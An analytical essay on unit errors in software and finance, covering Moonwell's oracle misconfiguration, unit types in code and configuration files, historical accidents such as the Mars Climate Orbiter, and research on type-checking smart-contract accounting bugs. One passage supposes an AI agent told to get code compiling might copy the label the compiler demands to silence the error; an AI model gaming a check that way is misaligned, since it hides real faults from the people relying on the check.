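Mikko Ohtamaa of the crypto firm Trading Strategy argued that an automated test should catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code. He found that Moonwell had tests, but none compared a price with a sensible value. He also gave the pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why. Because the prompt revealed that an address was wrong, even a perfect answer would be weak evidence that Claude would find the error in an ordinary review. Protos adds that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits in the week before. At that rate, the contributor would have had little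 time to study each feed address.

Moonwell's earlier commit *Merge branch 'main' into fix/oev-wrapper* contains a 321-line prompt for an AI agent that writes the service's contracts. The prompt mentions oracle security, oracle manipulation and "100% test coverage", but not the unit of a price. A separate file of standing instructions for Claude contains only one rule, on numbering new proposals. If the team still used these files in February, they gave the model general advice about oracle security but nothing specific to check.

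### The missing factor as a type error

Once the numbers have labels, the mistake is easy to catch. A ratio of 1.12 and a token price of $2,200 imply an ether price of about $1,960. In F#:

```
[<Measure>] type usd
[<Measure>] type eth
[<Measure>] type cbeth

let ratio    = 1.12<eth/cbeth>
let ethPrice = 1960.0<usd/eth>

let right : float<usd/cbeth> = ratio * ethPrice    // 2195.2
let wrong : float<usd/cbeth> = ratio               // compiler error
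```

Multiplying ether per cbETH by dollars per ether gives dollars per cbETH. With the exponents in the order dollar, ether, cbETH, (0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0) add up to (1, 0, −1). If the code leaves out the dollar price of ether, the result stays in ether per cbETH, and the compiler rejects the last line. The arithmetic also matches real quotes on a Trading Strategy page, where 1.121 ether per cbETH times $1,972 per ether is $2,210.61, and the listed price of cbETH is $2,210.

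The same labels would also catch some similar mistakes. Dividing by the ether price leaves ether squared in the result, and multiplying by the bitcoin price leaves ether uncancelled. The labels would not catch a week-old ether price, because it has the right unit.

Traders write "cbETH/ETH" for the price of one cbETH in ether, but the price's unit is ether per cbETH, the inverse of the pair read as a fraction. Someone who copies the pair into a label gets `<cbeth/eth>`. Multiplying this by dollars per ether gives cbETH times dollars over ether squared, so the compiler reports a unit error even though the numbers are right.

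These checks need a line of code like `wrong` for the compiler to examine. According to published accounts, Moonwell's error was in its configuration, which had the cbETH market read its price from a source that supplied only the ratio. To catch that error, the unit type has to be attached to the source itself.

### Who would have labelled the feed?

A contract reads a Chainlink feed by calling a function, `latestRoundData`, at the feed's address. The answer is an `int256`, a whole number that may be negative. According to Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference*, the answer can represent an asset price, the size of a reserve, or the lowest price in a collection of digital collectibles, depending on the feed. The function and its return type are the same for every feed, so only the address determines the unit.

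A program can read two more facts from the feed. The function `decimals` returns the number of digits after the decimal point, so the program doesn't have to guess the scale. With eight decimals, an ether price of $1,960 arrives as 196,000,000,000. Moonwell's code apparently scaled the price correctly, because the false price was $1.12 and wasn't off from that by a power of ten. The other function, `description`, returns text, usually the asset pair. The program can therefore get the dimension from the feed too, but only as text, which a type checker ignores.

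Moonwell kept its addresses in a JSON file. These two entries are for wrsETH, another token that represents staked ether, with the addresses shortened:

```
{ "addr": "0xe8dD...25ef", "isContract": true,
  "name": "CHAINLINK_wrsETH_ETH_EXCHANGE_RATE" },
{ "addr": "0xccC9...6ade", "isContract": true,
  "name": "CHAINLINK_wrsETH_COMPOSITE_ORACLE" }
```

The first feed gives a ratio in ether. The second presumably combines that ratio with the price of ether to give a value in dollars. The file records whether each address holds a contract but has no field for the unit, so the name is the only clue to it. If someone swapped the two addresses, the file would still be valid.

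Suppose Moonwell had used typed feeds, with each address labeled with the unit of its answer, and the cbETH market accepted only a feed in dollars per cbETH. An engineer adding the feed might copy "dollars per cbETH" from the market's requirement. The check would then find no conflict, the proposal would pass, and the bots would still take the tokens. Another engineer might look up the feed's unit instead. Chainlink's *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, the public listing for a feed of this ratio on the Base network, gives cbETH as the base asset and ether as the quote asset. If she copied that into the label, it would conflict with the market's requirement, and the check would fail before anyone voted.

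Types alone give no reason to expect the second outcome. The compiler error "expected dollars per cbETH" also shows the engineer which label to type to clear it. An AI agent told to get the code compiling could take the same shortcut, and so could an AI labeling tool that infers a feed's unit from where the program uses it. In each case, the label is based on the unit the program needs, when it should be based on the unit the feed supplies.

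Taking the label from the provider looks practical. Chainlink's listing for a dollar feed, *SCETH / USD*, has the code `USD_FX` in the field where the cbETH listing has `ETH_CR`, so a script could tell the two apart. Morpho, another lending service, already shows whether each feed behind its markets reports a market price or an exchange rate. For Chainlink and two other providers, it reads this from the provider's own list. Even without a type system, a deployment script that looked up the quote asset and stopped if it wasn't the dollar would probably have prevented the February loss.

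Types become more useful when a service builds prices from several feeds. Chainlink's list doesn't cover a combination that Moonwell assembled itself, and the combination's description is whatever text the developer gave it. For example, one on a Morpho market page reads "LBTC/BTC Moonwell Bounded Composite Oracle". With unit types, the checker works out the combination's unit from those of the component feeds, which a script can take from the provider's list, so nobody has to write a label. A raw ratio then stays in ether per cbETH whatever a developer calls it. People would still have to trust that the list is correct and that the address in the configuration is the listed one. The check would also have to run before the vote, because undoing a change took five days.

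A unit's scale can be lost at this boundary, as well as its dimension. In Morpho's interface, the `price` function returns a `uint256`, a whole number that can't be negative. Morpho's *Oracles* defines this number as the price of the collateral token in the loan token, with decimals equal to 36 plus the loan token's decimals minus the collateral token's. If the loan token has 6 decimals and the collateral has 18, the price has 24 decimals. If the collateral has 8, the price has 34. A developer who reuses the first setting for the second token is wrong by a factor of ten billion, but the type is `uint256` in both cases.

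### The right unit and an absurd price in November 2025

Three months before the cbETH error, Moonwell lost more money because a price feed gave a wrong value in the correct unit. On 4 November 2025, a Chainlink feed priced one wrsETH at 1,649,934 ether, or about $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes how, within 30 seconds, an attacker was using the false price to borrow large amounts of other tokens. The attacker made about $1 million, and Moonwell was left with almost $3.7 million of bad debt.

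The feed relied on market prices, and the theft of $129 million from the exchange Balancer had just disrupted the market for the token. An unsigned post on OKX, a crypto exchange, gives the correct value as 1.057 ether. If that is right, the reported price was about 1.6 million times too high.

Unit types would not have caught the November error, because the magnitude was wrong but the units were right. The label "ether per wrsETH" was true, and multiplying by the price of ether correctly gives dollars per wrsETH. Leaving out the ether price would have made the token look a few thousand times too cheap, but it looked far too expensive, which doesn't fit the passage where Rekt treats November as a second case of the missing multiplication. Rejecting prices outside a plausible range could have stopped both errors. Chainlink notes that most of its feeds no longer use their built-in minimum and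 maximum, and tells developers to consider adding their own circuit breaker.

A kind error is also possible here. A market price comes from trades, while an exchange rate reflects how much ether backs each token. Both are in ether per wrsETH, so only a semantic type could distinguish them. Moonwell's address book marks an older combined wrsETH oracle as deprecated and adds a new one next to the exchange-rate feed, so the team apparently switched from one to the other. Which is better depends on the risk in question. A disrupted market doesn't affect an exchange rate, but the rate may also stay high when traders have good reason to pay less.

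Moonwell had another oracle failure in this period. On 10 October 2025, during a market crash, Chainlink's prices on Base diverged from those on exchanges, and Moonwell took on $1.7 million of bad debt. Those prices also had the right unit. The three incidents together caused about $7.2 million in bad debt, roughly a quarter of it from the dimension error. Three failures at one service are too few to estimate how common each class is, but they are a reason not to treat "oracle misconfiguration" as another name for a unit mistake.

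A wrong price can also be plausible. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a mismatch between two settings at Aave, a larger lending service, priced the token wstETH 2.85% too low. The liquidations came to more than ten times the value that bots seized at Moonwell, but Aave's borrowers lost a much smaller share of the liquidated value because the bots had to pay nearly the full price. The price had the right unit, and a price limit loose enough to allow ordinary daily changes in crypto prices would have accepted it.

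### Units in ordinary configuration files

Most settings are simpler than a price feed. A configuration file in JSON or YAML, the two common formats, might contain `timeout: 30` or `max_memory: 512`, and neither format has a place for the unit. *Units Are Types. Let's Treat Them That Way* (Obi, 2026), a talk presenting Obi's own Python library, ucon, gives examples of the errors this can cause. In one, a service that expects milliseconds reads the 30 as 30 milliseconds and times out on nearly every request. In another, an alert with a target of 0.999 never fires because the program compares it with a percentage.

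The easiest remedy is to put the unit in the field's name, as in `timeout_seconds: 30`. This works in every format but, as with Kafka's setting for retention in hours, no program checks the name. Moonwell's address book did the same. A careful reader can tell from a name ending in `ETH_EXCHANGE_RATE` that the feed isn't in dollars.

Suffixes go further by putting information into the value. Kubernetes has the suffix `m` because it uses the same notation for memory and processor time, where `400m` is an ordinary request for 0.4 of a core. The suffix gives only a multiplier and the field determines the unit, so a processor value pasted into the memory field is still valid notation. A suffix that names a unit, as in `400MB` or `30s`, lets a program check that the unit is the one the field requires.

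Some configuration languages include unit types. Apple's Pkl has them for durations and data sizes, so an engineer writes `30.s` or `512.mib`, and a field of type `Duration` rejects both `512.mib` and a bare 30. Those are its only built-in unit types, so it has none for ether per cbETH. Many services also read only JSON or YAML, so a Pkl file must eventually produce a bare number. If a template turns `30.s` into 30 for a service that counts in milliseconds, the service gets the wrong value, but fixing that one template corrects every file that uses it.

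Obi's library keeps YAML and checks the units when a program loads the file. Each setting has a value and a unit:

```
timeout:
  value: 30
  unit: "second"
```

The program declares that `timeout` must be a time. Like Erlandson's coulomb, the library then converts between units of time and rejects an entry of 512 MB. Obi claims on one slide that validation rejects a wrong unit. That is too strong for the example on the slides, where the field specifies only a dimension, so a timeout of thirty minutes would load without an error.

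The library also handles some pure numbers, which unit types that follow ISO handle poorly. It treats ratios, percentages and "nines" (engineers' shorthand for reliability, in which three nines means 99.9%) as convertible units. A target of 3.5 nines becomes 99.968%, which allows 191 seconds of failure a week. This conversion would prevent the silent alert if whoever wrote 0.999 labelled it as a ratio.

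| Notation | Entry for 30 seconds | If the engineer thinks in milliseconds | If 512 megabytes ends up in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | `timeout: 30` | Enters 30000; program waits over eight hours | Program waits 512 seconds |
| Unit in the name | `timeout_seconds: 30` | Same, unless the name alerts the engineer | Same |
| Value and unit, with a check at load time | `value: 30`, `unit: "second"` | Enters 30000 and "millisecond"; program converts correctly | Program rejects the file |
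| Pkl duration | `timeout = 30.s` | Enters `30000.ms`, which is correct | Pkl reports an error |

The third column gives the best argument for writing the unit next to the value. An engineer who thinks in milliseconds and has to state a unit will write "millisecond", which makes her entry correct. Her label is good evidence because she knows what she meant. With a feed address, her intention doesn't matter because Chainlink has already set the unit, so she has to look it up or guess. An AI system that copies a timeout of 30 from another project is in much the same position. The number had a unit in the original file, but if the system adds "second" only because the format requires a unit, the check will accept the guess.

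It is unclear how many real incidents these formats would prevent. Obi's configuration failures are invented, and the accompanying figures cover how many developers use AI tools and how much code those tools help write, not how often a setting has the wrong unit. Splitting `timeout: 30` into a value and a unit also changes the file format, so every program that reads the file has to change too. A team can make that change in its own services, but not in software it buys or downloads. For that software, it can only rely on the developer's field names and check the file itself before deploying it.

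## Would unit checking have prevented well-known unit accidents?

The questions that decide the Moonwell case also apply to older accidents. A unit checker can stop an accident only if the wrong number is in code it examines. If the number comes from a file, a form or a person, its unit has to come with it, and somebody must have been able to find out the right unit. Of five well-known accidents, three in finance and two in flight, only one would have been easy to catch.

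### Two scaling constants in one function

In April 2021 an attacker took about $57 million from Uranium Finance, a crypto exchange that ran as a set of contracts on a blockchain. The exchange held pools of paired tokens, and a trader could put in one token and take out the other. To keep the price fair, the contract multiplied the two balances and required the product, after a fee, to be at least as large as before the trade.

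The contract worked in whole numbers, so it had to scale up the balances before it could deduct a fee of a fraction of a percent. Uranium had adapted its code from Uniswap, a larger exchange, which scales by 1,000 and takes 3 thousandths. Uranium's fee was 0.16%, or 16 ten-thousandths, so it needed a scale of 10,000. The new constant went into two lines but not the third. Slightly simplified, the code was:

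```
adjusted0 = balance0 * 10000 - amountIn0 * 16
adjusted1 = balance1 * 10000 - amountIn1 * 16
require(adjusted0 * adjusted1 >= reserve0 * reserve1 * 1000**2)
```

The test scaled the left side of the comparison by 10,000², or 100 million, but the right side by only 1 million, so it was 100 times too lenient. In a pool with 1,000 of each token, the product is 1,000,000. A trader who pays in almost nothing and takes out 990 of the second token leaves a product of 10,000. After scaling, the old and new products both equal 1 trillion, so the trade goes through.

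Both constants were in the same function, and whoever changed the first two lines knew the new scale. Even so, ordinary unit labels on the tokens would have missed the error. A bare 10,000 doesn't change a unit, so both sides of the comparison would have had the unit "first token times second token". The checker needs the scale in the type, for example by treating a ten-thousandth of a token as its own unit. The compiler would then have reported a mismatch between ten-thousandths and thousandths on the third line. Type checkers are good at finding the one place that an edit missed, whether a person or an AI system made the edit. A single named constant, used in all three lines, would have worked just as well and taken less work.

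### A file between two teams

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, in September 1999. Flywheels controlled which way the spacecraft pointed, and it regularly fired small thrusters to take momentum out of the wheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know the size of every push. A program on the ground, SM_FORCES, calculated the pushes and wrote them to a file.

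According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for that file required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 10 pound-seconds should have gone into the file as 44.5. It went in as 10, and the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds. Over nine months the small errors added up. The last planned course correction was meant to put the orbiter's closest approach to Mars at 226 km. Engineers later used the correct unit to calculate that the orbiter had come in at 57 km, and it could not survive below about 80 km.

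This was a scale error, so the type has to record the unit, as it does in F#:

```
let push = 10.0<lbf s>
let wrong : float<N s> = push                     // compiler error
let right : float<N s> = push * 4.45<N/lbf>       // 44.5
```

A unit checker would catch the error only if somebody had labelled the output as newton-seconds. The specification gave that unit, but the SM_FORCES developers had not followed the specification, and NASA concluded that they needed training in why it mattered. A programmer who had not read it might have labelled the output as pound-seconds. SM_FORCES and the navigation software, which expected newton-seconds, would then each have passed their own check. Neither check would have caught the mismatch, because the file passed between the programs contained numbers without units.

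To catch the mistake reliably, the file needed to include the unit, and the navigation software needed to read the unit and either convert the values or reject the file. Lockheed Martin ran the spacecraft from Denver and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) did the navigation, so a check that works only when one team compiles both programs would have helped little. The two organisations could have enforced unit types at the boundary between their programs by generating the file-writing and file-reading code from one machine-readable specification, which would probably have saved the spacecraft.

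Other measures might also have prevented the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. The spacecraft's software did the same calculation as the ground software, but in metric units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA thinks that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem. For the first four months, the ground software's output file had formatting faults and nobody used it. The team started using it in April 1999 and within about a week could see that it understated the thrust. They pursued the discrepancy by email but didn't file the formal report that would have forced someone to resolve it. The tracking also couldn't directly measure most of the thrust, because it was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth.

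The investigators list eight contributing causes, including thin staffing, poor communication and a lack of end-to-end testing of the ground software. *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter* quotes a JPL administrator who called the failure "an end-to-end process problem" and said that a single such error should not have destroyed the mission. He has a point, but a unit check in the file would have been one of the easier ways to improve the process.

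### The wrong unit on a payment form

Two Korean financial firms made nearly the same mistake, almost eight years apart. In April 2018 Samsung Securities, a brokerage, was due to pay staff a dividend of 1,000 won (about 94 US cents) per company share they held. An employee entered the right number with the wrong unit, "1,000 shares" instead of "1,000 won per share", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Ordered to Compensate for "Ghost Stock" Dividend Error*. About 2.81 billion shares that didn't exist, with a market value of 112 trillion won, appeared in staff accounts. The intended dividend must have been about 2.81 billion won, or $2.6 million. At least 16 employees sold some of the shares over 37 minutes, according to Aju Business Daily.

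On 6 February 2026, the crypto exchange Bithumb held a promotion in which customers opened a "random box" to win a small cash prize. According to Digital Today's *Bithumb mispayment incident spreads*, an employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and winners received 2,000 bitcoin each instead of 2,000 won ($1.40). Bithumb gave out 620,000 bitcoin in total, worth about $44 billion. If only the unit was wrong, it had meant to give away 620,000 won, or about $430.

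Some winners sold at once, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange briefly fell 17%. Bithumb restricted the affected accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7% of the coins (The Standard, *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users*). The Korea Times (2026) reports that Bithumb credited 249 users and paid about 2.5 billion won, or $1.6 million, in compensation.

Unit types would not have caught either error, although both are dimension errors, the kind they are supposed to handle best. Even if both firms had written their payout code with won, shares and bitcoin as separate types, the code would have had to accept more than one of them, because brokerages sometimes pay dividends in shares and crypto exchanges sometimes give away bitcoin. At the exchange, the form would have turned the employee's entry into a correctly typed 2,000 bitcoin, and every later step would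 have been consistent with that. The published accounts don't describe the screens, so it isn't clear whether the employees chose the unit from a menu, typed it or opened the wrong form. In any of these cases, the value would already have had the wrong unit when the type checks were applied.

These accidents also limit the argument for writing the unit next to the value, which assumes that people who know which unit they mean will write it correctly. The two employees presumably knew they were paying out won, but they entered the wrong unit by mistake.

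Both firms had decided to pay in won, one for a dividend and the other for a prize. To check the unit, each payout system needed a copy of that decision to compare with the entry. Rules announced in the South Korean Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) now require exchanges to automatically block payouts that "do not match the unit and the quantity as initially planned". Checking the quantity is sensible because a unit check alone would let through a prize mistakenly entered as 2,000,000 won. A third party must also check the entry, which matters because an employee who fills in both the plan and the payout can make the same mistake in both.

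Investigators in both cases said more about missing controls than about the unit. Bithumb's chief executive told legislators that a step requiring several approvals had been lost during a system upgrade, and that the company had not set up a separate account to cap event payouts. Bithumb held about 42,000 bitcoin and had credited customers with 15 times that many. It compared its books with its holdings once a day, while its rival Upbit did so every five minutes, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소* (임, 2026) reports that by October all five of the country's main exchanges were making this comparison at least every five minutes. Frequent comparison finds a wrong payout quickly but doesn't prevent it, and customers can sell the bitcoin within five minutes.

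A court found that Samsung Securities had no internal monitoring for its staff dividend system, according to The Korea Times (2021), which adds that the share price fell about 12% on the day of the payout. The Supreme Court later ordered the firm to pay the National Pension Service about 1.86 billion won, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*. A check that compared the amount paid with the number of shares or coins that actually existed would have stopped either payout, even without tracking units. It would not have stopped a small error, such as paying one bitcoin instead of one won from a promotional account that held enough bitcoin.

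### A fuel calculation on paper

On 23 July 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel between Ottawa and Edmonton, and its captain glided it to a landing at a disused military base in Gimli, Manitoba. All 69 people aboard survived, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-233 C-GAUN, Saturday 23 July 1983*.

The plane's fuel gauges were blank, so in Montreal the crew and mechanics measured the depth of fuel in the tanks with sticks and used a table to convert the depth to litres. They then had to convert litres to kilograms. The judge who led the official inquiry reconstructed the arithmetic in Lockwood's *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985):

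| Step | What they did | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | × 1.77 = 13,597, taken for kilograms | × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Still needed, out of 22,300 kg | 8,703 | 16,120 kg |
| Litres to load | 4,916, rounded to 5,000 | 20,036 |

The factor 1.77 gives weight in pounds, which was right for most of Air Canada's fleet, but the new 767s measured fuel in kilograms. The airline called the factor "specific gravity", a term that properly means density relative to water and has no unit, so the name did not show that the result was in pounds. The captain checked the figures and told the mechanics they looked "mathematically correct". The arithmetic was correct, and an ordinary type checker, which does not check units, would have accepted it too.

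At the stop in Ottawa they measured again, using a factor of 1.78. One mechanic testified that the captain worked out a total of more than 20,000 "units of fuel". The total matched what the crew expected because the second calculation repeated the mistake in the first.

No checker could have examined these calculations, because people did them on paper and with a circular slide rule. In a program with unit types, subtracting pounds from kilograms would have been an error, but only if the factor carried its true unit. If the program had asked for the fuel density in kilograms per litre, someone could still have typed 1.77. A limit on plausible densities would have caught that, since jet fuel always weighs close to 0.8 kg per litre.

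The crew could have found the right unit in their flight operations manual, which had a formula for kilograms and gave 0.80 for jet fuel. That morning in Edmonton, a fueller and the previous crew had done the conversion correctly on the same aircraft. Lockwood recommended a computerized system for the stick readings, and also sticks marked in kilograms, which would eliminate the conversion.

He called the idea that a "metric mix-up" had caused the accident "simplistic and inaccurate". Nobody would have needed the conversion factor if the gauges had been working, but a technician had left a circuit breaker in the wrong position, which blanked them, and Montreal had no spare for the faulty part. The airline's own rules forbade taking off with blank gauges, and the captain wrongly believed that maintenance staff could authorize an exception. Air Canada had not trained anyone in that cockpit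 to do the fuel calculation or decided whose job it was.

### The verdicts, and how far they generalize

| Accident | Class of error | Where the right label was | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance, 2021 | Scale | In the same function | Types inside the program suffice, if they record scale |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Scale | In the file's specification | Types needed at the boundary |
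| Samsung Securities, 2018 | Dimension | In the dividend decision | Types needed at the boundary, plus a second source for the unit |
| Bithumb, 2026 | Dimension | In the plan for the promotion | Types needed at the boundary, plus a second source for the unit |
| Gimli Glider, 1983 | Scale | In a manual | No program involved |

Moonwell's error belongs with the boundary cases. The table doesn't show that most unit errors happen at boundaries, though. Mistakes inside a program are easier to find in testing, so fewer of them may survive long enough to become famous. The five cases also can't show what share of wrong values are unit errors, because the list includes only unit errors.

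Luck also plays a large part in which errors become accidents. The Mars orbiter fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected because sunlight pushed on its lopsided solar panel. If the thrusters had fired only as often as planned, and the error had shrunk in proportion, the spacecraft would have arrived perhaps 12 to 17 km too low instead of about 170 km. It would probably have survived, and few people outside the project would have heard about the unit error.

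Small mistakes often stay private. *Bithumb 'ghost coin' incident happened two more times* (Kim, 2026) reports that Bithumb's chief executive acknowledged two earlier, very small mispayments when legislators questioned him. Official tallies can't reliably show how common such mistakes are. Korean exchanges reported 57 hacking and system incidents over six years, but *빗썸 25억·업비트 7.9억 보상···코인거래소 사고 6년간 57건* (한, 2026) points out that each exchange decided for itself what to count. To estimate how common unit errors are, researchers need a set of bugs chosen without regard to whether they involve units.

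## What share of wrong-value bugs can types detect?

In the most direct test so far, a type checker caught 29 of 57 accounting bugs (about half) in smart contracts, which are programs that run on blockchains. Smart contracts suit this kind of test because many projects pay outsiders to search their code for any serious bug, whether or not it involves units, before it goes live, and the reports become public. The share depends heavily on which bugs one counts, and it may be closer to a tenth for wrong values in contracts already in use.

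### Accounting bugs

*Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 516 serious vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022. Most came from Code4rena, which runs audit contests where anyone can search a project's code for bugs to earn a reward. Judges and the project's developers confirm which reports are valid and rate their severity. The other vulnerabilities came from published accounts of attacks on live contracts and of bugs that friendly hackers reported for a reward. The researchers excluded bugs that an outside user couldn't exploit, which left 341 contest bugs and 44 from live contracts.

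The study counted a bug as detectable if any of 37 published tools covered bugs of its kind, and assumed that the tools catch every bug of the kinds they cover. Even on that generous assumption, only about 20% of the bugs were detectable.

The researchers sorted the rest by cause. The largest group in the contests was "erroneous accounting", in which the code gets one of the business's own formulas wrong. These bugs made up 72 of the 271 contest bugs that existing tools couldn't find. *NumScout* (2025), a paper on another bug-finding tool, gives two examples: adding a fee to a user's balance instead of deducting it, and summing amounts of different tokens. The first mixes up two meanings within one currency, and the second is a dimension error.

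Accounting bugs can be very hard to spot. Compound, a large lending service, lost more than $80 million because of a mistake in its annual yield calculation. According to Zhang and colleagues, leading security firms had reviewed the code in nine rounds, and it had also undergone formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program against a specification.

### How ScType works

A member of that team later built ScType, a type checker for accounting bugs (Zhang, 2024, *Towards Finding Accounting Errors in Smart Contracts*). It gives each number up to three labels.

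The *token unit* is the currency, such as USDC (a token worth about a dollar) or WETH (a tradable form of ether). The *scaling factor* is the number by which the program has multiplied the amount. Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has no decimal fractions, so a contract stores 2 WETH as 2 × 10¹⁸ and 2 USDC as 2 × 10⁶. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm, describes a contract that assumed 18 decimals for every token, so it withdrew 10¹² times too much when the token was USDC. A type that included the scaling factor would distinguish amounts scaled by 10¹⁸ from amounts scaled by 10⁶.

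The third label, the *financial meaning*, goes beyond units. Zhang observes that most contracts do much the same things as banks, such as taking deposits, exchanging currencies and making loans, so a short list of meanings covers a lot of code. A "raw balance" is a user's money before the contract takes a fee. A "reserve" is money that belongs to the contract. A "fee" is what the contract charges for an operation, and a "price" converts one token into another.

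The user labels some of the contract's global variables and function inputs in a separate file, and ScType can also infer some of these labels from the code. Slither, an existing analysis tool, then breaks the program into simple operations and gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns it a value, so each name needs only one set of labels. ScType works through these operations one function at a time, calculating the labels of each result from the labels of its inputs. When the code calls another function, ScType follows the values into it if the user has included that function in the check.

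An operation that breaks a rule produces a warning. A program may not add or subtract amounts in different tokens, or compare amounts with different scaling factors. The rules for financial meanings take the form of tables. This is part of the one for addition:

| + | Raw balance | Price | Reserve | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw balance** | Raw balance | Error | Reserve | Error |
| **Price** | Error | Price | Error | Error |
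| **Reserve** | Reserve | Error | Reserve | Reserve |
| **Fee** | Error | Error | Reserve | Fee |

Zhang demonstrates the rules on a bug from a project called Tracer. A user exchanges USDC for WETH, and the contract charges a fee. In simplified form, the code is:

```
wethBalance         = usdcBalance * wethPrice
wethContractReserve = wethContractReserve + exg_fee
payout              = wethBalance + exg_fee      // should be minus
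```

Suppose the user pays 7,200 USDC when one WETH costs $3,600, and the fee is 0.01 WETH. Her payment is worth 2 WETH, so she should receive 1.99. The faulty line gives her 2.01. The contract also adds the fee to its own reserve, so it credits a total of 2.02 WETH for a payment worth 2.

The ScType user labels `usdcBalance` as a raw balance in USDC, `wethPrice` as a price, `exg_fee` as a fee in WETH and `wethContractReserve` as a reserve in WETH. Multiplying by a price changes the token but not the financial meaning, so ScType infers that `wethBalance` is a raw balance in WETH. The second line adds a fee to a reserve, which the table allows. The third line adds a fee to a raw balance, which the table forbids, so ScType reports an error.

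A checker that knew only units and scales would accept all three lines, because the payout and the fee are both amounts of WETH with the same number of decimals. ScType catches the mistake because the rule about fees and balances determines which sign the formula needs. Like a unit checker, ScType would still accept a fee of 0.1 WETH instead of 0.01.

### Half of the bugs in the test

Zhang ran ScType on 29 projects with 57 known accounting bugs, taken from the data behind the 2023 study. He classed 24 as out of scope, some because they were purely mathematical mistakes. The other 33, or 58%, were type errors, meaning they broke the kind of rule ScType checks. ScType caught 29 of these 33.

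His abstract gives the recall as 87.9%, or 29 out of 33 bugs, which measures how well ScType enforces its own rules. For a team that wants to know what share of its accounting bugs such a tool would find, the relevant figure is 29 out of 57, or 51%. Better engineering could raise this only to 58%, because the other 24 bugs break none of the rules. A later tool that applies the same sort of rules has a similar limit. In *Detecting Bugs with Substantial Monetary Consequences by LLM and Rule-based Reasoning*, Zhang and Zhang tested it on 40 accounting bugs, 19 of which fell outside its scope.

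Unit types without financial meanings can at best match ScType's 51% on these bugs, and would probably do worse, because they would miss mistakes like the one in Tracer. Most of the libraries and languages in everyday use provide unit types of this kind. But the existing tools that Zhang tried found only five of the bugs.

Roughly one in four of ScType's reports in the test was wrong. Zhang's slides list 29 correct reports and 11 false alarms, a precision of 72.5%. His short summary of the work gives a precision of 73.8%, with 31 bugs found in 50 contracts. That would fit 31 correct reports out of 42, so he seems to have counted a slightly different set.

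These figures count distinct bugs, so they understate the number of warnings. A wrong label spreads from one operation to the next, and one mistake can set off several warnings. NioTheFirst's *ScType*, the guide that comes with the code, explains that people inspected the warnings by hand to decide which were real. A developer would have to do the same without already knowing which were real.

### Live contracts have a different mix of bugs

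Among the bugs that existing tools couldn't find, accounting bugs made up 27% of those from contests but only 9% (three of 35) of those from contracts already in use. Price manipulation was the most common type in the second group, at 34% (12 of 35), compared with 6% (16 of 271) in contests.

In a typical case, a lending contract calculates the price of ether by dividing the USDC in an exchange's pool by the WETH. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the pool holds 400,000 USDC and 100 WETH, so the price is $4,000. An attacker adds another 100 WETH to the pool and takes out 200,000 USDC. The pool now holds 200,000 USDC and 200 WETH, so the contract calculates a price of $1,000. At that price, a customer who has borrowed 100,000 USDC against 100 WETH appears to have too little collateral. The attacker pays off the customer's debt and receives WETH worth $400,000. She then reverses the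 first trade to get her money back and keeps a profit of $300,000.

Unit types can't detect this attack because the price has the unit "dollars per WETH" both before and after it. The price is wrong because the contract used a source that anyone with enough money could manipulate.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of bugs matters. Suppose that all wrong-value bugs are either accounting bugs or price manipulation, and that a checker catches 51% of the first group and none of the second. It would catch about 37 of 88 bugs (42%) in the contests and one or two of 15 (about 10%) in live contracts, a roughly fourfold difference in rate. The live-contract figure rests on very few cases, and both figures leave out any wrong-value bugs that the researchers filed under other headings or considered detectable with existing tools.

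Zhang and colleagues think audits are particularly good at removing accounting bugs, which would explain why so few turn up later. If so, the main benefit of types in this field is catching bugs early that a good auditor would probably have found. That could save a project time and money, but it would prevent fewer thefts than one would expect from the contest figures. Projects that skip the audit would gain more from types.

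Neither set of bugs gives much evidence about configuration errors. Contest entrants see a project's code before launch, so they can't find a wrong address that somebody enters months later. The researchers also looked for attacks that send a contract specially crafted inputs, and left out attacks that involve anything outside the blockchain. A mistake in a service's own settings, like Moonwell's, doesn't fit that description well. These figures therefore don't show whether types could catch a larger or smaller share of wrong configuration values than of wrong formulas.

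### Robot code

Robotics has more data on physical units, but it doesn't measure what share of wrong-value bugs types can detect. *Dimensional Inconsistencies in Code and ROS Messages* (Ore, Elbaum and Detweiler, 2017) reports a search of 5.9 million lines of code that uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of shared software for robots. ROS programs exchange standard messages, and many of the fields in these messages have a fixed unit, such as metres per second for a speed. The researchers used these units as their starting labels, so programmers didn't have to supply any. Their tool tracked the units through the code and looked for places where they conflicted.

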